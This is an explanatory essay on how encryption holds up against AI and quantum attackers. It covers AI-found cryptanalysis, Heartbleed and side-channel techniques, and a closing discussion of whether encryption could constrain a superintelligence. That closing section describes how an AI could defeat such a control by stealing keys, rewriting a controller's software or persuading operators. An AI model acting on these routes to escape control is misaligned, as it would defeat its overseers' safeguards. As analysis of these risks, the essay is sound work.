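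The physical limits on brute force do little to protect a 2048-bit RSA key. Suppose a machine at the Landauer limit erases 20,000 bits per step at room temperature, the figure used earlier for testing an AES key. Running 2^112 steps would take about 80 terawatt-hours, which nine or ten one-gigawatt power stations produce in a year. No one can build this machine today, but it is physically possible.

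Nobody has proved that factoring needs anything like this much work, and such estimates can fall quickly, as one did for the related discrete logarithm problem. That problem is to find how many times someone multiplied a number by itself to get a given result. For one family of finite fields, the best method had a running time with the same cube-root shape for almost thirty years. In 2013 mathematicians cut it within months to about n^(log n), where n is the length of the input. This didn't weaken RSA, because nobody knows how to apply their method to factoring.

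### The factoring records

Researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, a 768-bit one in 2009 and an 829-bit one in 2020. The 829-bit number took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. In September 2026 the record rose to 896 bits, with Claude's help but without a new method.

Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, according to the formula. Six years of better hardware and a larger budget could account for that increase, so we can infer little from the record about whether AI can find better ways to factor.

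A 2048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. Scaling up from the 2020 record gives 6 × 10^14 core-years. Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, a guide for the New York Times, puts the time to break 2048-bit RSA at "many trillions of years", which is about right for a single computer. An attacker who could do 2^95 steps a year, the rate of the Bitcoin network, would need only 131,000 years for 2^112 steps. Even that is optimistic for the attacker, because the sieve needs far more memory than a key search and solving the equations requires machines that constantly exchange data.

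### Why longer RSA keys hardly help against a quantum computer

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time. It also uses a difference of squares, but it finds one by looking for a repeating pattern.

Take the powers of 12 and divide each by 55. The remainders are 12, 34, 23 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Halfway through the period the remainder is 34, and since 34² leaves 1, the number 34² - 1 = 33 × 35 is a multiple of 55. The largest number that divides both 33 and 55 is 11, and for 35 and 55 it is 5. Those are the two primes. (Some starting numbers don't work, but the attacker can try another.)

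For a 2048-bit N, the period is usually far too long to find by listing powers. Shor's algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Put a huge range of exponents into superposition and compute the remainder for all of them.
2. Apply an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. Amplitudes that are out of step with the repeating pattern cancel, while those in step reinforce each other.
3. Read the qubits. An ordinary computer can usually calculate the period from the result, and otherwise the attacker runs the algorithm again.

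Shor's algorithm needs far fewer steps than Grover's because every exponent contributes to the same pattern, which a quantum computer can exploit. Grover's algorithm has no such pattern to use, because only one key is right and all the others look equally wrong.

With ordinary multiplication, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so doubling an RSA key multiplies the steps by about eight. It also doubles the number of logical qubits the attacker needs. If each attack took exactly n³ steps, forcing an attacker to take 2^128 steps would require a key of seven trillion bits, nearly a terabyte. Bernstein and three colleagues worked out a version of RSA with keys of about that size in 2017.

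Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other widely used public-key method, is stronger than RSA at the same key length against ordinary computers. The sieve doesn't work on it, and a 256-bit key gives about 128 bits of security. Shor's algorithm breaks it too, and needs fewer qubits than it does for RSA because the keys are shorter.

Estimates of the hardware needed have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, but its error correction requires connections between distant qubits. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve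 key in minutes.

AI may be speeding this up. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a paper dated 23 November used AI-assisted optimisation to make the theoretical attack on 2048-bit RSA more efficient. All these figures are for machines that nobody has built. On such a machine, the attack on RSA would take hours or days, whereas D. and C. estimated that a single quantum computer would need about 69 million years to find an AES-128 key.

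### Lattice problems

Cryptographers have been preparing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. In 2024 NIST published two lattice-based standards: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures that anyone can check with the signer's public key.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in space. Steps of (3, 1) and (-1, 4), taken forwards or backwards from zero, reach every point of a two-dimensional lattice. Steps of (13, 13) and (18, 19) reach exactly the same points, but it is harder to see from them that the lattice contains a point as close to zero as (3, 1). Reaching it takes three steps of (13, 13) forwards and two of (18, 19) backwards. Finding a point close to zero, also called a short vector, is easy in two dimensions. It is much harder in hundreds of dimensions, because the best methods for finding very short vectors in a general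 lattice take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

ML-KEM uses a related problem called learning with errors. The public key gives the attacker hundreds of equations in hundreds of secret numbers, but each equation is slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, the attacker could easily solve them by eliminating one unknown after another. But elimination combines the equations, and their errors add up until they hide the answer. Finding the secret numbers amounts to finding an unusually short vector in a lattice.

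In an unstructured version, 512 equations in 512 unknowns have 262,144 independent coefficients. A structured version generates most of the coefficients from a few. The smallest version of ML-KEM arranges them in four blocks, each with 256 rows and 256 columns. Within a block, each row after the first is the previous row shifted by one place, with the sign of the number that wraps around reversed. The four first rows, which contain 1,024 numbers, therefore determine all 262,144.

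Mathematicians call this kind of block a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. The degree n is the size of a block (here 256), and the rank k is the number of blocks along each side (here 2). This structure makes keys smaller and computation faster. ML-KEM's smallest public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for FrodoKEM, a similar method without the structure.

For years, the structure seemed to help attackers very little. According to the official security analysis of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice" (quoted on Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog, 2026). Bernstein has long warned against relying on this.

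Some evidence supported his view. In 2016 Ronald Cramer and three colleagues published a fast quantum algorithm for some ideal lattices, which have a rank of 1, and a 2017 paper extended it. But the vectors the algorithm found could be about 2^√(n log n) times longer than the shortest one, too long to break encryption like ML-KEM.

### HAWK and its hidden symmetry

HAWK was a proposed signature scheme that also used structured lattices. It disguised the simplest lattice, the points with whole-number coordinates. The public key described the lengths and angles of a complicated set of steps through the lattice, and an attacker had to recover the simple grid from them. This is a version of the lattice isomorphism problem.

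Earlier researchers had solved versions of HAWK's problem that nobody used. In *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden extended an earlier attack to every number system that fits inside the real numbers, which HAWK's does not.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found another way to attack HAWK, using a symmetry of its lattice. Such a symmetry, called an automorphism, is a rotation or reflection that leaves the lattice looking the same, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Earlier work had proved that an automorphism beyond the obvious ones would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. The model found one and used it to speed up the search for the private key.

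The table combines Anthropic's estimate for the small test version with the logic-gate counts that The Hacker News (2026) reports for the full sizes.

| Version | Work before | Work after | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (test size) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

Anthropic published code that runs the full attack on the test size. It also described the result as halving HAWK's key strength, but that overstates the loss in bits of security, since the exponents fall by 28% to 41%.

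Both full sizes of HAWK are still impractical to attack, and the attack takes exponential time. But breaking HAWK-512 now takes less work than the 2^143 operations needed to search for an AES-128 key, and NIST requires at least that much for a new standard. To restore its strength, the designers would have had to double the key size, which would have removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK. They confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

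The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. Two copies of the model worked on the central idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other found a way to use it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

For about the same price, the same model reduced the security of a weakened version of AES by at most ten bits and did not reduce the security of the full cipher. This fits the view that public-key methods give a clever attacker more to exploit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers have scrutinized AES for a quarter of a century, while HAWK dates from 2022 and had been through two years of NIST's review.

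### A faster attack that nobody could run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for some of the structured problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also published a Lean-checkable version of the main claims.

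Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as about

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. If k stays fixed while n grows, this becomes n^(O(log n)). Such a running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The best earlier attacks take exponential time.

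CIRG found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its assumptions favoured the attacker, and it used AI models to optimise the attack before making the estimate. The number is so high because the constant hidden by the big-O notation is large. A running time of exactly n^(log₂ n) would be only 2^64 steps at n = 256, few enough to break ML-KEM.

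A simplified example shows how such an attack can be faster than the old one for large enough n and still be useless. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps, which makes n = 256 about as strong as AES-128. Suppose the new one takes n^(16 log₂ n) steps, which is still a generous assumption for the attacker. At n = 256, the new attack takes 2^1024 steps.

| Degree n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
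| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4096 |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one somewhere between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192. By then both need more than 2^2000 steps, while Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed about 2^399 operations in its history, so the difference in speed doesn't matter to a defender.

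The new attack also becomes much slower as the rank rises, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank while keeping n at 256. Aaronson, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the attack's dependence on rank. FN-DSA, a third signature scheme that NIST has chosen, instead has a low rank and reaches its higher security level with a larger n. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that no standard uses an n above 1,024, far below the sizes at which the attack would help.

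CIRG expects improvements in the near future. Justin Drake, a researcher for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, told his followers that "history points to large constants melting", according to The Block. The estimated number of qubits needed for Shor's algorithm, for example, fell by a factor of 200 in seven years. But that is a reduction of less than eight bits, and the work required by the new attack would have to fall by nearly 900 bits to compete with the old ones against ML-KEM's smallest version. Better engineering won't achieve that, so someone would need another mathematical idea, perhaps one that removes the penalty for rank.

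Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key methods available, but the result has lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The people who chose these standards had partly relied on structure not helping attackers at ranks above 1, and it was a surprise that it helped at all. Ordinary computers can also attack structured lattices somewhat faster than before. CIRG mentions separate attacks that use OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run in slightly less than exponential time.

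The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. The company found no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack with an ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search. The group has asked AI laboratories to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into attacking each one.

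CIRG recommends continuing to replace RSA and elliptic curves, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also wants NIST to standardise more public-key systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

Signatures already have an alternative that avoids lattices. SLH-DSA, a NIST standard built from hash functions, is slower and has large signatures, but the lattice attack doesn't affect it, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Public-key encryption has no such fallback, because strangers cannot securely agree on a key in Minicrypt, the world where only one-way functions survive.

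### Rumour and fact in late November

Before Anthropic published its papers, many people believed that AI had broken RSA. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) traces the scare to a few posts over the Thanksgiving weekend. On Friday 27 November, Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to CIRG's new website. As speculation grew, he explained that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement.

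Elon Musk then wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that a leading AI laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Metz reports that no one has cracked it, and nobody has produced a factored 2048-bit key or described a method for producing one. Anthropic's algorithm works on certain lattice problems and does not factor numbers.

A successful attack would be easy to demonstrate without revealing the method. Someone who could factor 2048-bit numbers could take a public challenge number, publish its two primes, and let anyone multiply them to check the answer. Without such a demonstration, a claim from unnamed people is very weak evidence.

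The cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson knew the main paper's title in advance and posted a hash of it so that he could prove this later. Before Anthropic released the paper, Michael DeBono recovered the title by using two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. The hash function worked as designed, but the title, though long, was too predictable for hashing to keep it secret.

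Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen the papers early, publicly reassured people that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders to calm it.

A US government statement revived the worry. On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The agencies did not name the systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes.

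Matishak and Martin (2026) write in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research. They point out that the NSA referred to companies in the plural and left its guidance on lattice standards unchanged. The agencies may have meant only what was already public, since results from both Anthropic and OpenAI bear on structured lattices, and ML-KEM is in use in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage. The agencies may also have known of unpublished discoveries. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

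The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, partly because adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later. For systems that cannot switch yet, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. It would be strange for the agency to suggest RSA if it knew of a practical attack, unless the attack worked only on shorter keys or the agency wanted to keep it secret.

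## Reaching the plaintext without searching for the key

RSA, ML-KEM and AES keys all come from a random number generator. If the generator is faulty, an attacker can work out which keys it could have produced and try only those. Cryptographers call the unpredictability of a key its entropy and measure it in bits. A 256-bit key has 256 bits of entropy only if all 2^256 values were equally likely.

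### How Debian lost its randomness

In September 2006 a programmer changed the version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, that comes with the Linux operating system Debian. The change was meant to silence warnings from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. According to Debian's account, the warnings involved two identical lines in different parts of the code. The programmer discussed them with the OpenSSL team, heard no objections, and disabled both.

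Removing one of the lines did no harm, but the other mixed fresh randomness into the pool from which OpenSSL makes its keys. Without it, almost the only entropy left was the 15 bits in the process ID, a number from 1 to 32,767 that Linux gives each running program.

The keys also depended on the type of computer and on whether a certain file existed. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) counted nine combinations of these conditions and generated all 294,912 possible keys for each common key length. A Debian key therefore had about 18 bits of entropy at most, whether it was 1,024 or 8,192 bits long. Generating the full list for one length took hours to days. An attacker could then find a server's private key by looking up its public key in the list.

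The fault also exposed some keys that people had generated on sound machines. DSA, a signature method, needs a fresh random number k for every signature. Each signature contains two numbers, r and s, that satisfy

s × k = h + x × r,

where h is a hash of the message and x is the private key. (The two sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by a public number.) Anyone who knows k can solve this for x. With so few possible values of k, Debian warned, merely connecting from a faulty machine could give away a good DSA key.

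Nobody reported the fault until May 2008, and installing the corrected software did not replace the weak keys. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers almost every day. Of the servers that had weak keys at the start, 30% still had them nearly six months later. Companies that vouch for servers' keys also kept certifying weak ones long after the announcement.

Some of these keys were still in use sixteen years later. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, collected 355,055 RSA keys that mail servers use to sign email and found that the Debian fault had produced 855 of them. Most were copies of one key belonging to an email company, but Cisco, Oracle and the password manager 1Password were also affected. Anyone with the old list could have signed forged email in these companies' names.

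A longer key would not have helped any of these people. OpenSSL's code was public for the whole twenty months, so a superintelligence that read every change to it could probably have found the fault on the first day.

### What a password adds up to

People often protect files with a password, which the computer turns into a key. Suppose someone picks eight characters at random from a set of 32. Each character adds five bits, so the password has 40 bits of entropy. Applying SHA-256 to it produces a 256-bit key that looks random. But there are only 2^40 possible passwords, so there are at most 2^40 keys to try. At a billion guesses per second, an attacker needs about nine minutes on average.

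A key-derivation function makes each guess slower. A simple one repeats the hash 2^20 times, about a million, before it outputs the key. At two million hashes per second, the user waits half a second. The attacker has to do the same work for every guess:

- **Without the function:** 2^40 guesses at one step each take 2^40 steps.
- **With the function:** 2^40 guesses at 2^20 steps each take 2^60 steps.

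The extra steps add 20 bits, so the average search at a billion steps per second takes 18 years instead of nine minutes. That is enough to stop a thief with one fast computer, but an attacker with the hashing capacity of the Bitcoin network would still finish in under a millisecond.

Slowing the function down further soon becomes impractical, because each extra bit doubles the user's wait as well as the attacker's work. Bringing a 40-bit password up to 128 bits this way would take the user's computer nearly five trillion years at each login. Lengthening the password is much more practical, because four more random characters from the same set add 20 bits with no extra computing.

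Good key-derivation functions also mix in a salt, a random value stored openly beside the encrypted file, so an attacker can't prepare one table of passwords and use it against everyone. Newer ones, such as Argon2, need a lot of memory for each guess, which reduces the advantage of custom chips.

The figure of 40 bits holds only if the characters were chosen at random, for example with dice, so that knowing about the user doesn't help an attacker. If a person made up the password, its entropy depends on how well the attacker can predict that person. A superintelligence that had read everything someone ever wrote might narrow the likely passwords to a million. Even with the key-derivation function, trying them all would take 18 minutes at a billion steps per second.

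### Heartbleed

A random key can still leak from the software that uses it. In April 2014 the OpenSSL project announced a flaw that people soon called Heartbleed. It was in a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected, by sending a short message for the other to echo. An attacker could exploit it as follows:

1. Send a message of a few bytes, but state its length as 65,535 bytes.
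2. The server stores the message in memory and copies 65,535 bytes, starting from the message, into its reply. It never checks the stated length against the real one.
3. The reply contains whatever was next to the message in memory, such as another user's password.
4. Repeat, because the contents of memory keep changing.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of popular sites with encrypted connections were vulnerable, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited sites. The flawed code had been in OpenSSL's public releases for two years.

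Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, at first doubted that the flaw could reveal a server's private key. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) gives their reasons. The flaw only lets an attacker read memory at higher addresses than the incoming message, and their server software loads the key at start-up, at a lower address. They had also searched gigabytes of leaked data without finding a key. To test their view, they put a vulnerable server online and invited anyone to steal its key.

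Two people succeeded within about nine hours, one with 2.5 million requests and the other with about 100,000. The engineers were right about where the key was stored, but there were other copies. Cloudflare later explained that when OpenSSL did a division during an RSA calculation, it copied one of the key's two secret primes and left the copy in memory.

An attacker can easily recognise such a copy. Each prime in a 2048-bit key takes up 128 bytes, so the attacker treats every run of 128 bytes in the leaked data as a number and checks whether it divides the public number N. If it does, dividing N by it gives the other prime. A hundred thousand replies contain about 6.5 billion such runs, so checking them all takes at most 2^33 divisions. Factoring N without the leak would take about 2^112 steps.

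### Reading a key from a power cable

Hardware can leak keys even if the software has no such flaw. The time and electricity a computation uses can depend on the key. Cryptographers call this kind of leak a side channel.

In the earlier RSA example, the receiver decrypted 13 by raising it to the power 27, the private number, and taking the remainder after dividing by 55. A computer does this by writing 27 in binary, as 11011, and working through the bits. It starts with 13 for the first bit. For each later bit it squares the result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by 13. After every operation it keeps only the remainder.

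| Bit of the private number | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start with 13 | 13 |
| 1 | square, multiply | 52 |
| 0 | square | 9 |
| 1 | square, multiply | 8 |
| 1 | square, multiply | 7 |

On a simple device such as an old smart card, squaring and multiplying can draw visibly different amounts of power. An attacker measuring the current would see square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply. Every square starts a new bit, and a multiplication after it means the bit is 1, so the attacker can read off 11011 without guessing. The same method works on a 2048-bit key but takes longer.

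Timing can reveal the same information from further away. Each 1 in the private number makes decryption slightly slower. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed how to recover the bits one at a time by timing many decryptions. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh used a related method to extract a key from an OpenSSL web server over a local network.

AES can leak in a similar way. Many programs store the S-box as a table, and the position of each lookup in the first round is a byte of plaintext XORed with a byte of the key. A lookup is faster if the processor has recently used that part of the table, so an attacker who runs a program on the same machine can learn roughly which position AES used. XORing that with the known plaintext gives part of the key byte, and lookups in the second round give the rest. The attacker finds the key bytes in small groups, without searching all 2^128 keys.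 Modern processors have AES instructions that avoid the table.

Programmers can defend against side channels by making the computer do the same operations in the same time whatever the key is. They can't easily be sure they have succeeded, because the processor may behave in undocumented ways. Side-channel measurements are usually noisy, and a superintelligence would probably need fewer of them than a human analyst. But it would still need some signal to measure, and a machine in a shielded room with its own power supply might not provide one.

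### What AI has found in encryption software

In 2026 AI systems began finding such software flaws in large numbers. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries before it found any mathematical attacks. These were coding errors, some of which could have let an attacker break the encryption. Anthropic made this claim in its July announcement, which did not give the number of flaws or the severity of each.

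The claim fits the results of CryptanalysisBench, where models exploited programming errors in ten of the fourteen schemes they broke in two hours. It also fits the history of OpenSSL, where the Debian fault and Heartbleed each went unreported for about two years in code that anyone could read.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. But Anthropic says people are struggling to check and repair all the bugs that models discover, and repairs can be uneven, as they were after Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues report that the 100 most popular sites had all installed the fix within 48 hours, but 3% of the top million sites with encrypted connections were still vulnerable almost two months later. Among sites that hadn't installed the fix after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month. One in seven of the sites that replaced them kept the same private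 key, which an attacker might already have stolen.

Operators the researchers emailed were 47% more likely to install the fix, so some of the delay happened because people didn't know they needed it.

### Devices and people

The plaintext is on the sender's device before encryption and on the receiver's device after decryption, so an attacker who controls either device can read the message without any key.

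*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives examples from the Snowden documents that go beyond tapping cables. The NSA has reached machines with no internet connection by using malicious software that spreads on USB sticks. It can hide such software in a hard drive's processor, where it is very hard to remove. The agency can also get private keys by court order, hacking or burglary. Even without the plaintext, it may be able to infer the contents from who is talking to whom and when.

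The essay also gives Heartbleed as an example of a bug that attackers exploited long before the public knew of it. Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence of this in traffic recorded at four sites, but they did find attempts to exploit the bug from almost 700 sources after it was announced, the first within a day. Four sites are too few to rule out earlier targeted attacks, but the essay needs better evidence for its claim.

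AI systems already have some of the skills for this kind of intrusion. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in "almost every piece of software we pointed it at" without human help, though the statement doesn't include a success rate. Attacking a program in a laboratory, with unlimited attempts and nobody watching, is also easier than entering a guarded network unnoticed.

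Anyone who can use a key can misuse it for money, out of fear, or because someone deceived them. Bribing a system administrator would cost far less than building the machines described earlier for finding a 128-bit key, which would require asteroid mining or trillions of quantum computers.

An attacker also needs to deceive only one employee. Suppose a deceptive message has a 1% chance of getting an employee to reveal a password. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 employees has a 95% chance of getting at least one password. The chance of guessing a random 128-bit key in 300 tries is about 10^-36. A more persuasive attacker could raise the 1%, but greater intelligence doesn't improve the odds of guessing a random key.

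### Can encryption constrain a superintelligence?

Omohundro's hope of constraining a superintelligence rests on systems that "require brute force searching for a 500 bit key".

Such systems would be secure, at least against attackers who try keys one by one, but it is hard to build a system that leaves an attacker no alternative to brute force. Omohundro's own example, an 84-character key that he said would stymie the entire universe, shows how easily this goes wrong. If its characters were random, each letter would appear two or three times on average, ignoring case, but L appears 11 times and the pair "ls" appears four times. The key also contains "asdj", which is typical of someone drumming on a keyboard.

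The string was probably typed by hand, so it has fewer than 500 bits of entropy. Even at three bits per character, it would have about 250 bits, which is still far too many to search. But the string is on a public web page, so if anyone used it as a key, an attacker could copy it.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a general reply to arguments like his, as made by the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. They had argued that many of the problems an AI would face are too hard for any computer, so even a very intelligent AI would not achieve much more than people do. The essay answers that a theorem about a hard problem applies to one exact task, and an agent can usually achieve its purpose by doing something else. The table applies some of the essay's examples to ciphers.

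| Way around a hard problem | Example from the essay | Use against a strong cipher with a random key |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an approximate answer | A tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest | None, because a nearly correct key produces gibberish |
| Rely on typical cases being easy | Route planning by delivery companies | None, because typical keys are as hard to find as any |
| Use a method that suits the input | Sorting numbers faster than arbitrary objects | A shortcut attack, if the cipher has one |
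| Use more computers | Data centres with millions of processors | One extra bit for each doubling |
| Change the problem | Lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow | Steal the key or the plaintext |

Omohundro chose a much better example of a hard limit than Naam and Myhrvold did, because ciphers resist the first two methods and most planning problems don't.

But the last row alone defeats his inference in many cases. Suppose engineers build a power station whose controls obey only commands that carry a tag computed with a secret 500-bit key. Nobody will find the key by searching, but the control computer needs a copy to check the tags, so an attacker who takes over that computer gets the key. With digital signatures, the computer would hold only a public key, but the attacker could still alter its software to skip the check, replace the controller, or persuade an operator to sign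 a command. Cryptography can prove that a command came from someone with the key, but it can't ensure that the machine obeys only such commands.

The essay's reply is also limited, because an attacker can change the problem only if some easier problem leads to the same goal. The essay lists many cases where one did, mostly against targets that were connected to the outside world and in daily use, but it doesn't show that every secret can be reached this way.

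### Secrets that would remain safe

Some of these attacks fail if nobody has the key any more. A company that wants to dispose of an encrypted disk can delete the key instead of overwriting the data. If the key was random and every copy is gone, an attacker who obtains the disk can't recover the key by bribing someone or breaking into anything. The attacker would have to search for the key, find a shortcut, or find another copy of the plaintext. If the owner used a one-time pad and destroyed it, even a shortcut is impossible.

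The hard part is making sure every copy is gone. Cloudflare's engineers knew where their key was stored but still missed the fragments that OpenSSL left behind. Data the owner meant to erase can also survive in backups, in memory chips and in the memories of people who read the plaintext.

Online connections can use the same idea. In the older way of setting one up, the user's computer encrypts a secret under the server's long-term RSA key. An eavesdropper who records the traffic and steals that key years later can decrypt everything. With forward secrecy, the two sides agree on temporary keys and delete them afterwards. A thief who later gets the long-term key can impersonate the server but can't read old recordings. Yilek and colleagues found that 48% of the servers with weak Debian keys agreed to use forward secrecy when their test program offered it. The current version of TLS normally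 uses it for every new connection. The two sides still use public-key cryptography to agree on the temporary keys, so a quantum computer or a mathematical advance could expose old recordings.

People who need to keep using a key have to guard it. They can keep it on an offline machine, or split it so that no one person holds it. To split a key in two, they pick a random number A as long as the key and compute B = key ⊕ A. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key, because A is random and B is the key encrypted with A as a one-time pad. If two guardians each had an independent 10% chance of giving in, an attacker would get both parts only 1% of the time. Against a superintelligence the chances might not be independent, because an argument that persuaded one guardian could well persuade the other.

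Destroying the key avoids this risk but does little to protect the kind of infrastructure Omohundro had in mind. It can keep a dangerous document unreadable, but a power station needs operators who can give it commands, and a superintelligence could try to influence them.

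## Choosing a key length against a future attacker

A company that learns its cipher is weak can re-encrypt its own files with a stronger one, but it can do nothing about copies that somebody else has already made. Storage is cheap, so an attacker can record encrypted messages today and keep them until faster machines or better mathematics come along. Whoever encrypts a message therefore has to pick a cipher and key that will resist attack for as long as the message needs to stay secret.

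Digital signatures are less exposed, because someone who learns to forge them in 2045 can't go back and install fake software in 2030. The exception is equipment that will still be checking old signatures in 2045.

### How long the protection has to last

The mathematician Michele Mosca described the problem with three numbers:

- x is how many years the secrets must stay secret.
- y is how many years it will take to move to stronger encryption.
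- z is how many years it will take an attacker to become able to break the present encryption.

If x + y is greater than z, the attacker will read some of the secrets while they still matter. The migration time, y, counts because people keep using the old encryption until the migration is finished, and the last message they send with it still needs x years of protection.

Suppose a hospital must keep records confidential for 50 years and needs eight years to replace its encryption, so x + y is 58. If it sends its records encrypted with RSA, and a quantum computer will be able to break RSA 20 years from now, the hospital is already too late to protect all of them.

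We can calculate z for brute force against AES, but not for a shortcut that a superintelligence might discover. If an attacker's capacity started at the Bitcoin network's level and doubled every year, z would be about 32 years for a 128-bit key and 160 for a 256-bit key. The hospital's 58 years fall between the two, so it can cover the risk from brute force by choosing the longer key.

### What governments recommend

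NIST grades new public-key methods by comparing them with a search for an AES key:

| NIST category | At least as hard as finding | Version of ML-KEM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an AES-128 key | ML-KEM-512 |
| 3 | an AES-192 key | ML-KEM-768 |
| 5 | an AES-256 key | ML-KEM-1024 |

Categories 2 and 4 are instead based on the work of finding two inputs with the same hash. NIST still approves all three AES key lengths.

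The NSA is stricter about the US government's national security systems. Its 2022 list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, requires AES-256 at every classification level. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains that these systems face well-resourced adversaries, possibly in wartime, and stay in service for a long time. Their data may need protection for decades after the equipment is retired. The agency considers symmetric ciphers safe from quantum computers if the key is long enough, and it rejected NIST's newer lightweight ciphers because they are designed for much less security than AES-256. In a March presentation, Stern (2026) still listed AES-256 and anticipated no major revisions.

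Germany's information-security agency, BSI, sets a lower target of 120 bits of security for the years after 2022 in its *Kryptographische Verfahren* (2023). AES-128 meets that target even after the biclique attack. The Swiss federal IT office, BIT, cites BSI's advice and recommends AES with 128-, 192- or 256-bit keys.

In the mailing-list thread *Update of BSI Technical Guideline*, the cryptographer Preuß Mattsson (2024) saw "zero chance" that quantum computers would brute-force AES-128 before ordinary supercomputers did. But he also wanted guidance on how long 128-bit keys could stay in use. BSI said in the same thread it recommends post-quantum public-key methods only in categories 3 and 5. It therefore accepts AES-128 but not ML-KEM-512, which NIST rates as equally strong. That caution seems reasonable, since estimates of the work needed to solve lattice problems could fall further than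 those for breaking AES.

The most urgent deadlines are for public-key encryption. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of 22 June 2026, cites the danger that adversaries will collect information now and decrypt it later, and sets deadlines for the government's most important civilian systems. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that a budget-office memo from the same month gives the remaining systems until 2035.

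| Deadline | Civilian federal systems | National security systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 |
| 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key agreement in the most important systems | Equipment that can't support CNSA 2.0 must go |
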